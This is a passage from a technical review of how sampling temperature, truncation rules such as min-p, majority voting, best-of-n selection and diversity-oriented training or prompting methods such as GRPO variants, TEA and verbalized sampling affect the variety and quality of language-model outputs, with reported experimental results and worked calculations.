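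After the training, they tested majority voting at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. A temperature of 1.2 gave the highest accuracy on both GSM8K and DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. Before the training, they had used 0.7, a value taken from an earlier study. They did not run the same comparison on the untrained model, so the size of the shift in the best temperature is uncertain.

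Huang and colleagues believe the best temperature rose because training had lowered the entropy of the model's outputs. This is plausible because training on majority answers makes common answers more common. Even at the higher temperature, voting helped less after training. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by 17.9 points before training (from 56.5% to 74.4%) and by 8.6 points afterwards (from 73.5% to 82.1%). The gain shrank partly because the trained model had fewer errors left to correct.

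### Voting among open-ended answers

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, November 2026), a study of small open models, found that a higher temperature made the selected answers worse. Ahmed and Elafifi drew 64 answers to each of 250 prompts: 120 open-ended requests, 80 questions that call for a prose answer, and 50 mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the main model and repeated the voting tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B.

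Their selection method uses agreement between answers instead of a reward model. A program groups answers with similar embeddings and returns the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it returns the most common final answer. GPT-4o mini then scored the selected text answers from 1 to 10. To check these scores, the two researchers rated 100 open-ended answers without seeing the scores, and ranked them in a similar order (a correlation of 0.79).

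On a larger set of 200 math problems, voting raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 59% with one sample to 67.5% with 32. On open-ended prompts, the best gain for any of the three models was 0.30 points out of ten, because the answers differed so little. For the question "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened the same way and differed only in which considerations they listed. When the researchers left out the grouping step and returned the most central of all 64 answers, the scores hardly changed.

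Ahmed and Elafifi measured this sameness by the largest-cluster share, the fraction of a prompt's samples that fall in its largest cluster. On the open-ended prompts, the median share was 0.38 for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.97 for the instruct version. The paper says both figures come from eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can't produce a median of 0.97, which matches 62 out of 64. The contrast was smaller on a separate set of 40 prompts with eight samples for each model, where the share was 0.75 for the base model and 1.00 for the instruct model. They acknowledge that the measure also treats answers with the same format as alike even if their content differs.

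The base model's answers were more varied than the instruct model's but scored lower. On the 40 prompts, its single answers averaged 5.53 points and its voted answers 6.20, while single answers from the instruct model averaged 7.75. The two models also differ in competence, and the base model ran without a chat template, which may have affected both its variety and its scores. The comparison therefore can't show what the instruct model would gain from more variety alone.

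Changing the instruct model's temperature is a more controlled test because the parameters stay the same. The table gives the results for the 120 open-ended prompts.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Voted answer against single answer, both at 1.0 | +0.22 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| Voted answer against single answer, both at 1.5 | +0.17 | −0.11 to 0.42 |
| Single answer at 1.5 against single answer at 1.0 | −0.81 | −1.07 to −0.56 |
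| Voted answer at 1.5 against single answer at 1.0 | −0.64 | −0.93 to −0.37 |

The higher temperature made the answers somewhat more varied, but voting helped no more than before. Voting at the higher temperature gave worse results than taking one answer at the default temperature. Ahmed and Elafifi also raised top-p from 0.95 to 0.98 when they raised the temperature to 1.5, which lets in more unlikely tokens, so temperature may not account for the whole loss. They ran this test only on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and did not report quality at 1.2 or 1.3, the range that worked best for Llama 2.

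### Why a higher temperature helped in some experiments

The selection method probably explains much of the difference between these results. If a higher temperature makes one answer in 16 unusually good and several others worse, a reward model can pick the good one, but a vote discards it because voting returns a typical answer. Voting can still benefit from variety in mathematics, where correct answers agree and wrong ones tend to differ from one another, but an open-ended request has no single correct answer for the samples to agree on.

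A good reward model might therefore have recovered more from the samples at temperature 1.5. With Gaussian quality and a perfect reward model, best-of-16 would make up for the 0.81-point loss if the higher temperature raised the standard deviation of quality for each prompt by 0.46 points. The study doesn't report this standard deviation, and an imperfect reward model would need a larger increase.

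The effect of a higher temperature also depends on whether it ruins some answers or makes all of them slightly worse. If 40% of a model's answers become unreadable and the reward model always rejects them, best-of-16 becomes roughly best-of-10. With Gaussian scores, that lowers the expected best score by only 0.23 standard deviations. If every answer gets slightly worse, selection can't avoid the loss. The voting study looks closer to this second case. Voting for the most central answer should have filtered out a minority of broken ones, but it recovered little of the 0.81 points lost.

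Models also differ greatly in how well they tolerate a higher temperature. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six models' accuracy fell because more of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, and their share of wrong answers did not rise.

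Post-training affects how well a model tolerates high temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, but Hermes 3 8B, a different tuning of the same base model, lost 19. A temperature of 1.3 may therefore work for one tuned model but ruin many samples from another. La Rosa used only 50 questions from each test, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the largest are far too big to be due to chance.

RLHF and self-training both tend to concentrate probability on common answers, which leaves more room for a higher temperature to help. But if the model is as certain as GPT-4o was about A and B, no ordinary temperature makes a useful difference.

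### Min-p and other truncation rules

Truncation rules are designed to make high temperatures safer by removing unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Top-nσ sampling keeps every token whose raw score is within n standard deviations of the highest.

In the earlier example with 100,000 unsuitable tokens, the one suitable token has a probability of 0.68 at temperature 1.5. Top-p with a setting of 0.95 therefore keeps about 84,000 unsuitable tokens to reach a total probability of 0.95. Min-p with a setting of 0.05 removes all 100,000, because each is far less than 5% as likely as the suitable token. If the program applies top-p before the temperature, only the suitable token remains.

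The 2024 paper that introduced min-p reported that the method improved both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the paper's human ratings and found that the published analysis had omitted a third of them, those for plain temperature sampling. They compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p for quality and diversity at three temperatures. After correcting for multiple testing, they found a significant advantage for min-p in only one of the 12 comparisons, for quality at temperature 3.

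They also ran GSM8K on base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models at temperatures from 0 to 3. When they tried the same number of settings for each sampling rule, min-p was no better overall. The original ratings were weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures, but outputs at those temperatures were worse than at ordinary ones.

La Rosa's results help explain the conflicting claims by showing that truncation mainly restores accuracy lost at high temperatures. Among models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no truncation rule clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although the test was too small to rule out gains of up to 9. Among those that lost accuracy, every rule raised it at 1.3, and the best rule for each model and test brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

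Newer rules are designed to work at any temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) argues that top-p and min-p let in more low-quality tokens as the temperature rises. It proposes cutting the list where the raw scores drop sharply, which keeps the same tokens at every temperature. La Rosa notes that the paper's GSM8K results show a difference between the rules only above temperature 2, well beyond the settings most developers use.

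These tests measured the quality or diversity of outputs without selecting among them, so they don't show whether truncation would increase the gain from best-of-n. Truncation could help a fragile model by reducing wasted samples at temperatures of 1.2 or 1.3, but it can also remove the alternatives that a higher temperature was meant to restore. In the peaked example, the second token is 4.4% as likely as the first at temperature 1.5. Min-p at 0.05 removes it, and all 16 draws are the same again. At temperature 2, the second token is 9.5% as likely as the first, so min-p keeps it.

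## Trials of training and prompting methods that aim to keep samples varied

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind many of the models in the pass@k experiments, depends on varied samples as much as best-of-n does. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely. Lambert's four responses, which scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, have advantages of 1.43, −0.65, 0.39 and −1.17. If all four had scored 0.2, every advantage would be zero, and the prompt would have no effect on the model apart from any KL penalty, even if a much better answer were possible.

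Exact duplicates always produce such ties. With semantic duplicates, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in score. Four paraphrases that score 0.507, 0.503, 0.505 and 0.502 get the same advantages as Lambert's four responses, so training pushes as hard towards the highest-scoring paraphrase as it would towards a much better answer.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

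Samples in a group often tie when a checker gives only pass or fail. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets every answer wrong in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. In a partly trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Xiong and colleagues found that 35% of prompts produced only correct answers in a group of four, compared with 10% in a group of 256, so most of these ties would have disappeared with more samples.

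One approach is to discard tied groups, in which all responses to a prompt receive the same reward. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) do this in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*. For the remaining prompts, they take a response, find the tokens where the model was least certain, and generate several new continuations from those points. Discarding ties avoids useless updates, but it tends to remove the hardest problems, where a rare correct answer would be most informative.

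Xiong and colleagues instead keep sampling until the outcomes differ. Their best version draws responses in rounds until it has enough correct and incorrect ones, up to a limit of 32, and then trains on a balanced selection of four. On four sets of mathematics problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four and 45.9% for a method that discards ties. GRPO with groups of 16 reached 47.3%, so most of the benefit came from drawing more samples, which the adaptive method did more efficiently. Each training step still took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four. The main results are for single answers. In a separate pass@k test, the method's advantage was largest up to about eight samples and then shrank.

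### Slow learning from a perfect ranking

Training is also slower when samples receive nearly equal rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time RLHF needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance (the square of the reward spread) raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The theorem applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

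Repeated answers limit this variance because it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent samples, and that difference is zero when the samples are identical. The toy policy has a collision probability of 0.81, so on a reward scale from −1 to 1, the variance is at most 0.38 for any reward model.

A reward model that works well for best-of-n selection may work badly for training. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for it. But that reward model can still give nearly equal scores to all the answers a model is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

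The experiments trained Pythia 2.8B and treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality. One reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores, reducing their variance to 0.11. Another had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly. True quality rose much more slowly in training with the perfectly ranked scores than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, some inaccurate reward models even improved true quality more than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, their inaccuracy began to matter, and true quality levelled off sooner or fell.

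The theorem is about the plain RLHF objective. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would undo a uniform compression but can't separate equal scores.

### Training for the best of n

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of a single response. Developers who plan to use best-of-n can instead maximize the expected reward of the best response in a batch. *The Best of N Worlds* does this with an objective called max@k. Its method credits each response with the best score in every possible batch of k responses from the training group that contains it. With pass-or-fail rewards, max@k is the same as pass@k.

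The table applies the rule to Lambert's four responses with k = 2, after the same normalization that GRPO uses.

| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under max@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | −1.17 | −0.82 |

The response that scored 0.5 loses its positive advantage because its credit from the three pairs that contain it totals 1.7 (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5), which equals the average for the four responses. The two weakest responses get equal advantages because neither adds anything to a batch that contains a better response.

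The max@k calculation requires a training group larger than k, so aiming at best-of-128 would take more than 128 responses per training prompt. Li and colleagues use fewer with Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), which is based on their formula for predicting the expected best score from the upper tail. They assume that the top part of each prompt's scores (the top half at their usual settings) follows a Gaussian curve. From 64 training responses, they take the 16 with the highest scores and calculate the lowest score (r), mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of those 16. The expected best score is then about μ + cσ, where c depends on how many samples developers plan to draw later. For 128 samples, c is about 2.7.

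To increase μ + cσ, TEA replaces each of the 16 scores, u, with

(u − r) + c/(2σ) × [(u − μ)² − (r − μ)²]

up to a constant factor. The first term favours responses that are well above the threshold, and the second stretches the tail by favouring those far above its mean. Li and colleagues set negative results to zero, give the other 48 responses zero as well, and then subtract the group's average.

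If the scores follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only responses that score above about 1.5 keep a positive value. These are the top 7%, or about four of the 64. A response that scores 2.5 gets nearly three times the weight of one that scores 2, compared with only 1.25 times under GRPO. If all the scores are equal, both terms are zero, so TEA can't learn from a tied group either.

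Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on general instructions with each method, drawing 64 responses per prompt. The 8-billion-parameter reward model used in training then scored responses to 250 new prompts, and the table gives the average scores. The last column is the difference between the best-of-128 and single-sample scores.

| Training method | One sample | Best-of-16 | Best-of-128 | Gain from selection |
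|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the division | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.28 |
| GRPO with the division | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 12.68 |
| Max@k, with k = 32 | −1.63 | 8.30 | 12.19 | 13.83 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 13.14 |

TEA beat GRPO without division by the standard deviation by 1.57 points at best-of-128, but it was already 1.71 points ahead with one sample, so it had raised scores in general without making selection more useful. Adding the division raised GRPO's best-of-128 score by 0.98 points, which accounts for a large part of TEA's lead. Against this stronger baseline, TEA's lead grew from 0.13 points with one sample to about 0.6 with 16 or 128, which is better evidence that TEA helps selection.

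Max@k gained about half a point more from selection than GRPO without the division, but its average score before selection was lower, so the two scored almost the same after selection. Doubling Max@k's training group to 128 responses did not help. Li and colleagues ran this competing method themselves, and they acknowledge that earlier studies found improvements from training directly for best-of-n.

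The methods in the table used the same number of training responses but trained for different numbers of steps. Li and colleagues used a validation set to choose when to stop, and stopped GRPO without the division after 100 steps and TEA after 425. When they compared the two after 450 steps each, on a larger set of 500 prompts, TEA led by 0.99 points at best-of-128.

The benefit for selection was clearer in a larger model. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TEA's lead over GRPO without the division rose from 0.8 points with one sample to 2.9 with 16 and 3.5 with 128. Li and colleagues did not report the stronger baseline for this model. They found that the planned number of samples works more as a setting for how heavily to weight the tail than as a match for the number actually drawn. Planning for 512 samples instead of 128 reduced the lead at best-of-512 from 1.52 points to 0.46.

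To check these reward scores, Li and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, as a judge to compare the selected responses. On Qwen3-4B, the reward model scored TEA's best-of-128 response higher on 73% of prompts, while the judge preferred it on 58%. On the Llama model, the judge preferred TEA to GRPO without the division on 61% of prompts and to GRPO with the division on 54%. The 54% result is close enough to an even split that it could be chance. The answers probably improved, but by less than the reward scores suggest.

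### Rewarding unusual answers

Other methods reward variety itself. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar text. As the model writes, a small network predicts how the next token will change the model's internal representation of the text. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, and it applies only when the sampled token is not the model's most likely one. The network keeps training, so the bonus for a particular kind of continuation shrinks as that kind becomes familiar.

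They tested the curiosity bonus on four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, drawing ten responses per prompt. On Reddit summaries, ordinary RLHF raised the average embedding similarity between Gemma 2B's responses from 0.54 to 0.70. With the bonus, similarity was 0.67 and the average reward was slightly higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.90. Across the four models, the bonus recovered only 6% to 18% of the variety in meaning that RLHF had removed from the summaries. On general instructions, it recovered 17% to 48%, with average rewards between 0.03 lower and 0.11 higher than under ordinary RLHF.

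GPT-4 also gave the curiosity-trained models slightly higher quality scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, so the added variety did not make single answers worse. Ten responses per prompt would have been enough to estimate best-of-10, but Sun and colleagues report only average rewards, which don't show whether the unusual responses were ever the best in a batch.

They also tried a heavier KL penalty on Gemma 2B, which made the outputs more varied and lowered their rewards. Kirk's team had found that heavier penalties reduced variety in LLaMA 7B, so the effect evidently depends on the training setup.

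*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a variant of DPO that changes which responses the model learns from. DPO usually trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response in a pool to the lowest-scoring one. The variant instead sets a reward threshold and trains the model to prefer the most unusual response above it to the least unusual response below it. In the batch of seven river metaphors and one thief metaphor, standard DPO would probably prefer the best-worded river metaphor. The variant would prefer the thief metaphor if it scored above the threshold, and would reject one of the weaker river metaphors.

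The rule ignores how far a response exceeds the threshold. A low threshold may therefore fill later batches with mediocre responses that best-of-n would never select, while a high one may leave no unusual response to prefer. The most unusual response in a pool may be unusual because it is bad, so *DIVE* (2025), which also chooses varied responses for preference training, removes extreme outliers before choosing.

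*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained values and requires no new reward. The paper reports that the method produced more varied answers to open-ended questions in three model families while keeping most answers correct. The test measured the variety and correctness of the whole set of answers, not the quality of the best one.

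### Asking for several answers at once

A user can also get different answers by asking for several at once. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for, for example, five responses with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, developed this prompt after finding that annotators prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness.

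If a reward model learns this preference for familiar text, its reward includes a bonus proportional to the text's log-probability under the base model. The optimal policy then raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the earlier example with two equally rewarded correct answers, the common one remained nine times as likely as the rare one. If the bonus has the same weight as the KL penalty, the odds are squared and the common answer becomes 81 times as likely.

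Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of responses with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply to this request, but that the reply contains several different answers. They drew the same total number of responses with each prompt they compared. In creative writing, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. More capable models gained more from it. Very long lists lowered response quality, so the group used several short lists.

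The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks for may not be necessary. On simple questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to generate all the answers. With up to 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 94% with verbalized sampling and 92% with the plain request. With GPT-4o, the figures were 87% and 93%. In tests with newer models and up to 512 responses per prompt, *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling.

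Gacha Decoding uses random numbers from outside the model. To write a story, the model first decides which choices will shape it, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the first choice, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next choice that fit the earlier picks, and writes the story once it has a full plan. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead, the Vendi score for 128 chat responses fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because it favoured options near the middle of each list.

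With Opus 4.8, about 55 Gacha responses were as varied as 256 from list prompting. Gacha kept most of its variety even when the model always chose its most likely token. Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, it worked better in models that followed instructions better. Ordinary sampling tended to be less varied in the larger models on chat and image prompts.

Geng and colleagues counted only responses whose quality was above 95% of the average for direct sampling on the same prompt. This prevents bad answers from inflating the diversity score, but an excellent response counts no more than one just above the threshold. The comparison also matches the number of responses rather than the amount of computation, and Gacha requires several lists before each response. A developer with a fixed number of tokens could use them to draw more direct samples instead. PlanSearch, which varies the plans behind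 programs in a similar way, raised the share of problems solved, but only above a certain number of tokens.

As with temperature, best-of-n benefits only if a wider spread of scores makes up for any fall in the average. Testing this would require scoring all the responses from each prompt and comparing the best ones at equal compute.

### Removing duplicates and sampling again

Removing exact duplicates before scoring leaves the reward model fewer texts to score and doesn't change the result of best-of-n, because an identical copy of each removed text stays in the batch. A batch of 16 samples from the toy policy contains about 2.6 distinct answers on average, and only those need to be scored.

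Other selection rules do depend on the copies. In the earlier example of a softer best-of-n, a batch had 15 copies of a common answer and one rare answer that scored a point higher. Keeping only one copy of each answer raises the rare answer's chance of selection from 15% to 73%. Majority voting would stop working without the duplicates, because it selects the answer with the most copies.

Removing semantic duplicates can lower the best score. If a program keeps one random paraphrase out of eight and their scores are Gaussian, the one it keeps will score on average 1.42 standard deviations below the best of the eight. Some or all of that gap may come from the reward model's errors, so a reader may not notice the loss.

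Sampling until a set number of answers differ can add a better answer to the batch, which removing duplicates can't, but it may take many draws. The toy policy needs about ten draws to produce two distinct answers and about 162 to produce 16. The additional answers are useful if the common answer scores worst, but if it scores best, all the draws after its first appearance are wasted.

An ordinary batch of 162 samples would contain about the same 16 distinct answers, so the method's only advantages over best-of-162 are that it requires scoring fewer answers and can stop early on prompts where answers vary more. Xiong and colleagues' adaptive sampling during training is similar, but it continues until the outcomes differ rather than the texts. List prompting may need far fewer tokens to produce distinct answers, because the model's earlier answers are in its context.

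These methods also make samples dependent, and the standard KL formula is an upper bound only for independent samples. If a model gives two answers equally often, and a program keeps sampling until it has both and returns the better one, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula for two samples gives 0.19. Answers from a single list are not independent either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reasonably pools responses from many lists to measure their variety, but pooling doesn't make them independent for selection.

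The error can be much larger in a collapsed model. If the toy policy's common answer scores worst and a program samples until it has 16 distinct answers, the true KL divergence is more than 4 nats. A researcher who counted only the 16 scored answers would report 1.84 nats.
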